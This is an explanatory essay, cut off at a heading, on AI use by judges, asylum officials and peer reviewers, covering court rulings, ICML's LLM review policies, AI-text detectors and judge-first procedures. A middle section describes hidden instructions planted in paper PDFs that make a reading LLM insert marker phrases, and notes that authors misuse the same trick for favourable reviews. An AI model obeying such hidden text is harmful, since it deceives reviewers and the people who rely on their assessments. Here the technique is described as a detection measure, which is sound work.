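In a decision of August 2025, Christopher McNall, a British judge in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, chose to disclose that he had used AI. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the ruling as apparently the first of its kind to be published in the United Kingdom. Eleven taxpayers with about £15 million at stake wanted HMRC, the British tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents. The judge had to decide only which documents HMRC must search for and disclose, and he left the tax dispute itself for later.

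In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), McNall said he had used AI mainly to summarize the documents. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He thought the application suited this approach well because it was a separate procedural matter that he could decide on paper. The parties had set out their positions entirely in writing, he heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

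He said the decision was still his because he was the decision-maker and his name was at the end of it, and because he had weighed the arguments and framed the order himself. He cited a higher tribunal's principle that a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge has brought "their own independent judgment to bear".

The ruling does read like the work of someone who thought about the case. McNall described both sides as polarized and took a middle course. He ordered a further search for two categories, narrowed two others and refused the fifth, which covered HMRC's internal views and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities. He also departed from the tribunal's usual rule by making HMRC disclose documents that hurt its own case, because he doubted that its earlier search had been adequate. A judge who only approved a summary of either side's position would probably not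 have arrived at this order.

But a fair reader of the decision can't rule out that the judge depended on a summary. A judge who had read only the one-page asylum summary could still write careful reasons about the two dates, and a reader without the transcript could not tell that an explanation was missing.

The risk in *VP Evans* was lower because Judge McNall listed only five written submissions and their enclosures as the documents he had considered, and barristers for both sides knew exactly what they had argued. If a summary had left out one of their main points, they could have noticed that it was missing from the ruling and sought permission to appeal. McNall's reasons for thinking the case suitable are therefore more persuasive than his assurance that the judgment was "entirely mine". They also suggest a sensible limit, which is not to use summaries for evidence whose credibility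 is in dispute. He vouched for the accuracy of the summaries but did not mention omissions or say whether he had read the submissions first.

British courts have since included AI document summaries in official pilots. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the senior judiciary has described these pilots and wants AI to support judges' decisions without replacing them. Similarly, Canada's Federal Court will not use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without first consulting the public, but AI may help it process large volumes of information if a person verifies the result, according to Mondaq's *Using AI In The Courtroom And Emerging Issues*.

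### What leftover traces prove

If judges do not have to disclose their use of AI, outsiders mostly learn of it from mistakes, such as a chatbot's line that the judge forgot to delete or a citation to a case that does not exist. Courts then have to decide whether the mistake shows that a machine did the judging.

A judge in Oristano, Italy, who handled minor civil cases, ruled against a Sardinian company and left part of a chatbot's reply in the text of the ruling. In the fragment, the chatbot suggested wording a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the approach already selected. The company's lawyers argued that the judge had used AI improperly. In a ruling reported in October 2026, the Court of Appeal in Cagliari decided that the fragment did not prove this.

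UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*, citing the Polish outlet Interia, reports that the appeal court found that a trace of a conversation does not by itself show that the judge delegated the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the final decision. The court concluded that AI had played a secondary role and upheld the ruling. According to the article, a 2025 Italian law allows judges to use AI only for preparatory work. The company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court.

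Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec reached the opposite result in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). He annulled an arbitrator's award that cited nonexistent legal authorities. The arbitrator had dismissed a care home's claim for about C$1.2 million for places it had kept available, because the home had given notice of the dispute far too late.

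Sheehan annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it. He rejected the argument that it was wrong in law, partly because a legal error is no ground for annulment and partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause. The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been correct, but the parties had selected him from a list of ten names and were entitled to a decision from him. Sheehan also stressed that writing reasons helps a decision-maker catch a mistaken first impression.

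He accepted that deciders may use researchers, clerks and translation aids and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. The Tribune, a student newspaper, reports that the award's citations led to unrelated judgments. It also reports that Sheehan held that an arbitrator cannot delegate his decision to a third party, let alone a language model.

The content of the traces partly explains the different results. The Oristano fragment concerned wording and referred to an approach that someone had already selected, which is consistent with a judge who made up his mind and then wanted help with a paragraph. The arbitrator's citations were part of the legal argument. Nobody can weigh an authority that does not exist, so no person had done the weighing at that point in the award, whatever tool produced the text. A fake citation is therefore better evidence of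 missing judgment than a leftover chatbot reply, though the reply is better evidence of AI use.

The courts also had different powers. An appeal court can usually reconsider the case and replace a poor assessment with its own. Sheehan could not re-examine the merits of the arbitration, so he had to let the award stand or annul it.

The inference in Cagliari is still generous to the judge, because the fragment does not show who chose the approach. He may have asked the chatbot an hour earlier which side should win, then deleted the answer. The appeal court seems to have put the burden of proof on the company, which had no access to the rest of the conversation. A clean text would have proved even less, since a judge who delegated everything and then proofread carefully would leave no trace. Leftover chatbot text and invented citations are also unlikely to reveal that a judge relied on a summary,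 because he would normally write his own sentences and cite real cases.

### Justice Opperman's reasoning

A South African judge addressed the same problem in July 2026 without deciding what had happened. *FJL v TGO* concerned two children whose father wanted to move them from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge had ruled that they should stay at the private school while the father sought permission to appeal, and three judges of the Johannesburg High Court agreed. One of them, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate judgment about the acting judge's text.

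According to ITWeb, she found 11 discrepancies in it, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a reference to a case that did not exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

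Her reasoning about AI is therefore conditional. Section 34 of South Africa's Constitution gives people the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. If "the true decision-maker was a machine", she wrote, the parties did not get the hearing they were entitled to under section 34. This would hold even if the machine's answer was right. In this case, three judges had just agreed with the outcome.

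Opperman also held that a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view and must not come from a process that hides how the conclusion was reached. She described judicial authority as "human, accountable and transparent". It is not obvious how this fits with the Canadian Judicial Council's view that judges need not generally disclose their use of AI. A judge who publishes full reasons but took the facts from an undisclosed summary has revealed his argument without revealing where it came from. The two positions are perhaps compatible if disclosure depends on the task, so that a judge need not mention a spelling checker but should mention a tool that condensed the evidence.

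In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to ITWeb, the system summarizes the submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes. Letting a machine draft the award goes well beyond what the Canadian guidelines allow a judge to do, but a court could have the parties check summaries and still leave all the weighing to the judge. The asylum claimant already knows that the police arrested her twice, so she would need only a few minutes with the one-page summary to see that her explanation was missing.

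## The view that no AI may be used at any step, and how bans are checked

Some institutions forbid all AI help rather than trying to separate acceptable from unacceptable help. Some critics want the British asylum summarizer banned outright, but full bans are most common in peer review, where researchers assess each other's papers or grant applications before a conference, journal or funder accepts them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 notice in which the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI. In peer review, the submitted paper is the record. The reviewer decides what the assessment says, and others use it to choose which papers to accept.

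Under a full ban, nobody has to decide how much AI help is too much. A Quebec judge who asks for a summary has to work out whether it is descriptive or normative, whereas a reviewer under a ban only has to know whether she used AI. The reviewer also learns about the paper directly from the paper, so software can't have left out an important detail, though she may still miss one herself.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in AI research, had some reviewers work under a ban on large language models (LLMs) and others under a more permissive policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers afterwards. Of 425 who had worked under the permissive policy, 36.5% said they had used an LLM in at least one way it prohibited. Of 732 under the ban, 22.5% said they had used one at all. The groups aren't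 strictly comparable, because people who liked using AI tended to choose the permissive policy. But reviewers who thought they might have broken the rules often blamed uncertainty about what was allowed, as well as their workload, and a ban removes most of that uncertainty.

There are also reasons for a ban besides the difficulty of drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. Among 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, most mentioned the rules, but 22% wanted to protect their own judgment or responsibility, and 12% thought peers should do the reviewing however capable AI is. One reviewer hoped that the people reviewing their papers had actually read them, and felt obliged to do the same for others.

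A ban also has drawbacks. About three-quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and as many said it improved their reviews, though people are not very good judges of such benefits. AI may also catch mistakes that people miss. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws. Some respondents objected that unenforceable restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The strength of that objection depends on how well anyone can check a ban.

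### ICML's two policies

ICML banned all use of LLMs in reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organizers asked 500 past reviewers about keeping the full ban, and 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. Around 40% said they would struggle without AI help in writing and might stop reviewing. The sample was small, but the split persuaded the organizers to adopt both policies.

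ICML's Policy A prohibited the use of LLMs at any stage of reviewing. The one exception was "inadvertent use in tools that are not traditionally LLM-based", such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers.

Policy B let reviewers feed the paper into an LLM if the tool did not train on their data and limited how long it kept that data. They could ask it clarifying questions about the paper and use it to look up background concepts, search for related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to judge the paper's quality or significance, find its strengths and weaknesses, propose points or an outline for the review, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. Both policies required reviewers to read the whole main text, but not the appendices.

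Policy B also prohibited asking for a summary of the paper. Agarwal and colleagues explain that summarizing was the most popular use they excluded, and that they did so because it conflicted with their aim of keeping human assessment central. ICML's permissive policy was therefore stricter about summaries than the Canadian guidelines for judges. In the workflow ICML suggested, the reviewer reads the paper, writes her own summary and forms her verdict without the LLM, and returns to it only to polish the text. However, she may ask any number of clarifying questions, and a dozen answers could add up to a summary.

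Authors and reviewers both influenced which policy applied. Authors required Policy A for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29%) and allowed either policy for the rest. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 2,726 chose A, 5,711 chose B and 8,387 accepted either. Anyone who required A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. The organizers gave each reviewer a single policy for all the papers they reviewed and displayed reminders in the reviewing system. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organizers assigned nobody who strongly preferred B to A.

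The ban applied to reviewers, but area chairs, who read the reviews and recommend whether to accept a paper, received no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM, and nearly half of those who described their use said they had used it to synthesize the reviews. An author who insisted on Policy A could therefore get reviews written without AI but still have an area chair who relied on a machine summary of them.

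### What the comparison of the two policies found

ICML built a randomized experiment into the assignment. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, it switched 1,686 to Policy A at random and left the other 15,191 under B. Papers under A had only Policy A reviewers, while papers under B could have a mixture of Policy A and Policy B reviewers.

| Outcome | Switched to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
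|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length was clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated the reviews under B 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, perhaps partly because they were longer.

A second comparison covered reviewers who had accepted either policy, of whom ICML randomly assigned 1,008 to A and 912 to B. On the 940 papers that received a review from each group, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points. The quality ratings did not differ noticeably either.

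The ban therefore made the reviews a little shorter but did them no other measurable harm, and it did not change how many papers were accepted. This does not show that AI has no effect on a reviewer's judgment, because the experiment compared policies and many reviewers ignored theirs. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classified 48% of the reviews from the group randomly assigned to A as human-written, compared with 35% from the group assigned to B.

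If this gap of 13 percentage points reflects the real difference in AI use, and using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, the group averages would differ by only 0.04, which is within the comparison's margin of error of about 0.07. But the real gap could be wider, because an LLM that only helps a reviewer understand a paper may leave no trace in her text. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under A reported using an LLM, against 91.5% under B. If the real gap were that large, the experiment would have detected an effect of 0.3 points.

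The average scores would also match if AI had raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount. Neither comparison therefore measured how independent each reviewer's score was.

### How the hidden marker works

To catch reviewers who broke Policy A, ICML hid instructions for LLMs in the papers' PDFs, using a method from Rao and colleagues. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The hidden instruction told any LLM that read the PDF to include both phrases in the review. Software then searched each review for its paper's two phrases. Someone read every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was pointing it out.

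False alarms are rare because each paper's two phrases are drawn at random. Suppose a reviewer writes without AI and happens to use ten of the 170,000 phrases. Her choice of words can't have influenced the draw, so the chance that both of the paper's phrases are among her ten is (10/170,000) × (9/169,999), or about 1 in 320 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A were like hers, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 6,000. ICML's estimate for all those reviews together is 1 in 10,000. With only one phrase per paper, there would be about three false matches on average under the same assumptions.

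Rao and colleagues used a random phrase rather than features typical of AI writing because some people naturally use such features, even ones that are rare overall. A check for those features would accuse these people every time they wrote a review. With a random phrase, a person's style makes almost no difference. The guarantee also holds if human writing changes, for example because people pick up habits from AI text.

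The marker misses some cases. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The organizers acknowledge that a reviewer can avoid the check, and the check was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

ICML also bans authors from hiding instructions for LLMs in their papers, and may reject all of an offender's submissions, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*. Authors who do this usually want a favourable review, while the organizers used the same technique only to leave a trace of LLM use. A court or ministry that copied it would have to add hidden text to its decision-makers' copies of the evidence. It would presumably also need to keep a clean original and be able to prove that nothing else had changed.

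### What a flag proves

The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under Policy A. The 506 reviewers who wrote them were about 4.5% of the roughly 11,300 who had to follow the ban.

ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of those reviews. The heaviest penalty was the rejection of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each submission has to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and ICML rejected the papers whose nominated reviewer was among the 398 caught. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong therefore lost their papers too.

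Agarwal and colleagues claim only that a flagged reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing the review, and they don't judge the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. The evidence supports little more than that. A reviewer might read the paper closely, decide to reject it, and then attach the PDF and ask an LLM to write up her reasons. She would break Policy A and the check would probably flag her, but the judgment would still be hers. The two phrases would look the same in her review as in one generated entirely by an LLM. The organizers suspect that the marker mostly catches people who upload the paper and paste the answer straight into the form, and they may well be right.

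The lack of a flag proves much less than a flag does. If a reviewer asks an LLM for a one-page summary, never opens the paper and writes the review in her own words, her text will usually contain neither phrase. The marker is very good evidence against someone who copies an LLM's output, but it does not reliably detect dependence on a summary.

Other measures suggest that far more people broke the ban than the check caught. Of the survey respondents under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, even after Kim and colleagues had excluded everyone the check caught. Pangram classed only 52% of a sample of reviews of Policy A papers as human-written. These figures measure different things and none is the true rate, but the check's 1.5% is almost certainly far too low.

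The same test flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to upload the paper and set no penalty for a flag. The ban may have roughly halved the most visible kind of use, but this is uncertain because most reviewers had some choice over which policy they followed.

### Declarations, detectors and supervised rooms

A signed declaration is the easiest check to run. It states the rule exactly and gives the institution grounds to punish a breach, and ICML stressed that the reviewers it punished had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs. But at least a fifth of the survey respondents who had made that promise broke it. The respondents were probably more conscientious than average, since reviewers with the conference's top award made up 41% of them but only 25% of all reviewers. The problem extends beyond academia. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 employees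 in which about half said they had used AI against their employer's policy, and more than half had concealed their use.

People may be more honest about using AI if they aren't penalized for admitting it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed LLMs in 2026 but required everyone to disclose their use. It used AI-text detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely. ICLR said it would act on a paper only if a person found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

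AI-text detectors need no hidden text or cooperation from the writer, and they now make very few mistakes on text that is wholly human or wholly machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest version of Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One author works for Pangram, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose LLM, did about as well with a simple prompt. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector for scientific text, also called SnapJudge, wrongly flagged no human peer reviews and caught nearly all AI-written ones.

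Text that a person wrote and an LLM then polished is much harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested peer reviews with Pangram and GPTZero, two detectors that can label a text as AI, mixed or human.

| Type of review | Labelled "AI" by Pangram | Labelled "AI" by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
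| Written by a person, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by an LLM | 98.3% | 95.8% |

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 750 wrongful accusations. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, but that figure is for AI-generated text and is weak evidence of how well Pangram judges reviews that were only polished with AI.

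Saha and colleagues consider a full ban more enforceable than a rule that permits AI only for polishing, because flagging a polished review is correct under a ban but a false accusation if polishing is allowed. The organizers would have to count "mixed" texts as violations, though, and even then Pangram would classify 75% of polished reviews as human, and GPTZero 10.5%.

Counting mixed texts as AI use also puts more honest writers at risk of false accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels as AI and accepted less confident verdicts. They could not measure how many AI-assisted essays the detectors missed because they did not know which applicants had used AI, and anyone who enforces a ban has the same problem.

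Even a perfect text detector would only show whether a person or an AI wrote the words. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. In one part of their test, people wrote stories in their own words from an LLM's ideas. The detector Pangram correctly classed 96% of these stories as human prose, but this didn't show where the ideas came from.

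General-purpose LLMs can sometimes identify the source of the ideas too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognized AI ideas in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. This would probably not work as well on a peer review or an asylum refusal, because a person or a machine might make ordinary points such as "the control group is too small" or "the dates conflict". An LLM also could not infer from a refusal what a summary had left out.

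Another drawback of using an LLM as a detector is that it may be able to identify anonymous reviewers. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous ICML reviews from 2020.

An institution could have people make decisions in a supervised room, using a record and a computer that it supplies, without network access. This would prevent a decider from using AI or reading a machine summary during the session, whereas markers and detectors can only reveal traces afterwards. It wouldn't show what he had read the day before. Error rates for such rooms do not seem to have been published for peer review or official decisions. ICML could hardly have supervised nearly 18,000 reviewers this way, but a ministry could do it for a sample of its decisions.

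In a 2026 experiment that came closer to controlled conditions, NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteers, paper by paper, to review unaided, with open-ended LLM help, or with more structured help. Those assigned LLM help used it inside the conference's own reviewing system, which should make it easier to see what help they received. This setup does not stop someone in the unaided group from opening another tool.

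### Spelling, translation and search

A ban on all AI needs exceptions, because AI now comes built into ordinary software. Spelling correction is the easiest case to exempt, since a reviewer has already formed her view by the time she uses it. The case is less clear if her grammar checker offers to rephrase a paragraph and she accepts. ICML's exception covers inadvertent use of tools that are not traditionally based on LLMs. A grammar checker is probably such a tool, but she accepts the rephrasing deliberately.

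Limiting the exception to spelling and grammar makes sense because a reviewer who asks an LLM to polish her review could submit a criticism she never made. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs asked only to polish a review sometimes added new content, especially when they also had the paper or were not told to preserve the meaning.

The problems with translation software depend on what it translates. If a reviewer writes in Chinese and has software turn her finished review into English, the judgment is hers, although a detector may well flag the result. Banning this would be hard on people who are less comfortable in English. About a third of the respondents to the ICML survey had spent less than three years at an institution that works mainly in English.

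Translating the record is riskier because it comes before the judgment. Unlike a summary, a machine translation of the claimant's interview leaves nothing out, but our asylum official would still be reading the software's wording. The choice of verb might determine whether the official reads that the police "arrested" her or only "stopped" her. An official who can't read her language needs a translation, so a strict ban would require a human translator, at least for the passages that decide the claim.

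Search engines now often put an AI-written overview above their results, so a reviewer who looks up an earlier paper may read a machine summary of it before she clicks a link. ICML's exception protects her from punishment, which is fair because she did not ask for the summary. But it can still influence her as much as one she requested. An institution that cares about the decision-maker's judgment, and not only about misconduct, would have to supply a search tool with overviews switched off.

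### Records that already contain AI text

Some of the material a decision-maker has to read may come from an LLM. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18%) to its 2026 position paper track for substantial AI use. Saha and colleagues report that the organizers combined results from the AI detector Pangram on short passages with authors' declarations and checks on submission patterns. News reports in an asylum file may also contain AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed about 118, so an official could not always find out which reports contained AI text.

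ICML's ban restricted what reviewers did with LLMs, so a reviewer who read an AI-written paper did not break it. This is sensible, since she could not assess the paper without reading it. However, if the authors had an LLM write their abstract, she first reads a machine summary of the paper. The authors put their names to that abstract and have to answer for it, and she can check it against the paper. The same goes for a statement that a claimant's lawyer drafts with AI, which the official has to consider as part of the case even if AI chose the words.

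A summary produced by the decider's own institution is different, because neither party has adopted it. The judge who hears the asylum appeal could stop using AI entirely and still find the one-page summary in the file if the official who refused the claim had left it there. To protect the judge's reading, a ban would have to keep such summaries out of the file and also forbid him to make his own.

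## The view that the person must judge before seeing any machine output

A ban on all AI also deprives the official of any useful information in a summary. A different approach lets him read the summary, but only after he has read the record and written down a provisional judgment with reasons. He therefore finds the explanation on page 41 before the summary can lead him to expect a contradiction.

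Judging first also produces evidence of independence, because a judgment the person wrote before opening the summary shows fairly directly what they would have decided without it, which no hidden marker or text detector can show.

In one respect this view is more permissive than the Canadian guidelines for judges, because it would let an official look at a credibility score after he has reached his own view of the claimant.

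### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In January 2023, a Colombian judge decided an appeal about a young boy with autism. The boy's mother wanted their health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for transport, and a lower court had ordered the insurer to do both. The judge upheld the order, and his ruling quoted four questions he had asked ChatGPT, with the answers. These included whether a child with autism was exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant such claims. The answers mostly favoured the mother.

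Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case to determine, among other things, whether a judge or a machine had decided it. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, published in August 2024, the Court held the ruling valid, essentially because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT.

The Court inferred this from his testimony and the layout of his ruling. He testified that he had made the decision himself and used ChatGPT only to supplement it. In the ruling, he first states his position, cites the constitutional provisions and an earlier case with very similar facts, and concludes that the fees are a barrier to healthcare. He then announces that he will use AI to "extend the arguments" of the decision.

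Neither the testimony nor the layout of the ruling is strong evidence of when he made up his mind. The testimony is his own account of conduct that the Court was examining. The layout of a ruling is largely conventional, and nobody would conclude that he chose the outcome before looking up the law just because this ruling gives his position before the applicable law. He could equally have asked ChatGPT first and put the answers near the end. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, had already calculated that ChatGPT's text made up about 29% of the ruling and pointed out that the questions covered the main legal issues.

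The Court's conclusion is still plausible. The lower court had already ruled for the mother and the earlier case supported the same outcome, so the judge probably didn't need ChatGPT to reach his decision.

Even though the judge had decided before using ChatGPT, the Corte Constitucional faulted him for copying an answer that named the wrong law as the source of the exemption, although he said he had verified the information. It also held that judges should not ask a general-purpose tool how to resolve a case. It allowed them to use AI to summarize texts, and its instructions on that use do not require the judge to form a view first. The judge had given ChatGPT no details from the file, so the Court did not have to consider the case of a judge who reads a machine summary of the evidence before deciding.

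Colombian judicial guidelines issued after the ruling require judges to verify AI results, disclose their use of AI and keep a detailed record of it, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. If such a record had included a dated first judgment, the Court would not have had to infer the order of events from the judge's account.

### Forensic examiners who record findings before context

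Forensic scientists judge evidence before seeing information that could bias them, for reasons unrelated to AI. An examiner who has already looked at a suspect's fingerprint may see matching features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

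*Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the evidence and see the suspect's material later. The FBI put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because it had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield. Official investigators found circular reasoning in that error. An expanded version of the method also covers other relevant information, and *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For instance, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before she sees the suspect's handwriting.

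The fingerprint procedure is the closest model for a locked judgment. In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (2014), the examiner first sees only the mark from the scene. She annotates its clarity and features, and records whether it is good enough to identify someone, good enough only to rule someone out, or of no value. If it is usable, she then sees the known print, compares the two and records her conclusion. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which 170 examiners marked up prints before and after seeing the known print, so researchers could compare each examiner's markups.

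Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, tested how context affects people who have already locked in an opinion. They recruited 252 people involved in investigating deaths, many of them medical examiners or forensic pathologists, and gave them four real cases, each involving a single gunshot wound. Some participants saw the autopsy photographs first and gave an opinion they could not change. They then received a narrative and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide, and gave a second opinion. Others received the same material in the reverse order.

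In the first case, one group of participants started with the autopsy and later received the suicide context. Before the context, 22 of them called the death a homicide and two called it a suicide. Afterward, three called it a homicide and 28 a suicide. The final opinions alone would not have shown how far the group had moved.

But locking in an opinion first didn't stop the context from influencing participants. By the published counts, across all four cases, those who received the context last gave a final answer that agreed with it 193 times out of 262 (74%), compared with 141 out of 272 (52%) for those who received it first. The most recent information seems to have had more effect, which is the opposite of what supporters of a judgment-first rule would hope for.

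These figures are somewhat uncertain because 35% to 56% of the answers in each group were missing. The context also contained facts that an examiner may properly use to decide how someone died, so changing an opinion was not necessarily a mistake. A summary of a transcript that the official has already read should contain no new facts, so it may have less influence.

### Radiologists who diagnose before seeing the software's findings

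An experiment with X-rays comes closer to this situation, because the software examines the same image as the person. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering both procedures tested in the experiment. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the software's results immediately. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them, and could then revise it.

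The radiologists who saw the software's results from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who diagnosed first. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, which made agreement easy. When the software flagged a finding as present, the first group agreed with it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

Radiologists who diagnosed first later revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the software. This reluctance to revise isn't obviously good, because the software was more accurate (94%) than both the radiologists who saw its output immediately (91%) and those who diagnosed first (90%). Diagnosing first seems to have protected some radiologists from the software's errors and led others to ignore good advice. Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with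 lay people had mixed results.

An official who has read all 60 pages is probably more like these radiologists than the death investigators, since the summary is only another reading of the same material. If so, the main risk is that he will dismiss a summary that is right about something he missed.

### The procedure for an asylum transcript

The asylum office could apply the same order with fairly simple software. The software would lock the summary until the official had submitted his first judgment, and would save each version.

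| Step | What the official does | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the 60 pages without access to the summary | Which pages he opened and for how long, but not how carefully he read them |
| Record and lock | Writes "grant" or "refuse" with reasons and page numbers, and can no longer edit them | What he concluded before the summary, and which evidence he relied on |
| Open the summary | Reads the summary, while the system saves the exact version and the time | What the summary included and left out, and that he opened it second |
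| Log and explain | Confirms or changes his judgment, and cites the pages that justify any change | Whether he moved toward the summary, and whether the transcript supports his reason |

Suppose he writes, "Grant. The dates differ because the police arrested her twice (page 41)." He then opens the summary, sees the alleged inconsistency and keeps his decision. An auditor can tell that the summary left out page 41 and that the omission didn't change the outcome. If he had switched to a refusal because of "inconsistent dates", the auditor could see that he had already explained the dates in his first judgment.

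The lock is essential, because without it he could rewrite the first judgment to match the second. But it only controls the office's own summary, and he could still paste the transcript into a chatbot on another computer before he writes anything. The office would therefore need some of the checks used to enforce bans.

### The time a summary saves

The most obvious objection is that this procedure gives up much of the benefit of a summary. The savings reported in the Home Office pilots imply that officials without the tool took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. Officials who had to judge first would presumably need that long, plus a few minutes to read the summary and explain any change in their judgment.

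British asylum officials must already read all the evidence before they decide. If they do, requiring them to judge before seeing any machine output takes away only a summary's help in finding their way through a transcript. If they lose much more time than that help would save, the summaries were probably saving time partly because officials read less of the transcript. An office that objects to the lost time should therefore find out how the summaries were saving it.

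The radiologists averaged about three minutes per image in both groups, but this is weak evidence that judging before seeing the software's output takes no extra time. Few radiologists took part, their speeds varied widely, and all of them had to look at the X-ray whether or not they saw the output first.

The office could use the procedure only for some claims, such as those that depend on whether the claimant is believable. It could not easily restrict the procedure to refusals, as American insurance laws restrict human review, because the official has to read the documents in the right order before he knows the outcome. Software could still save time after the first judgment, for example by drafting the letter from his locked reasons.

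### Careless first judgments

An official who knows a summary is coming may treat his first judgment as a formality. He could skim the transcript, write "refuse, dates conflict" and rely on the summary for anything he missed. He would have followed every step, but the locked judgment would show what he thought after a quick look, which may differ from what he would have decided if no summary existed.

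Neither Dror and colleagues nor Fogliato and colleagues measured this effect, since neither study had a comparison group that expected no further information. The radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that they didn't see their first diagnoses as placeholders, but this is only slightly reassuring, because people who cling to a first judgment may also cling to a careless one. An official might then make a mistake because he expects the summary to correct it, and keep to his mistaken judgment after reading the summary.

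Requiring reasons with page numbers would make skimming harder, although an official could still collect a few page numbers quickly. It might work better to withhold the summary in, say, one claim out of five, chosen at random after he locks his first judgment. That judgment would then be final. Since he couldn't predict which claims would be chosen, he would have to take every first judgment seriously. But he would lose the summary's help in a fifth of his claims, including any corrections it would have prompted.

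### Corrections and deference

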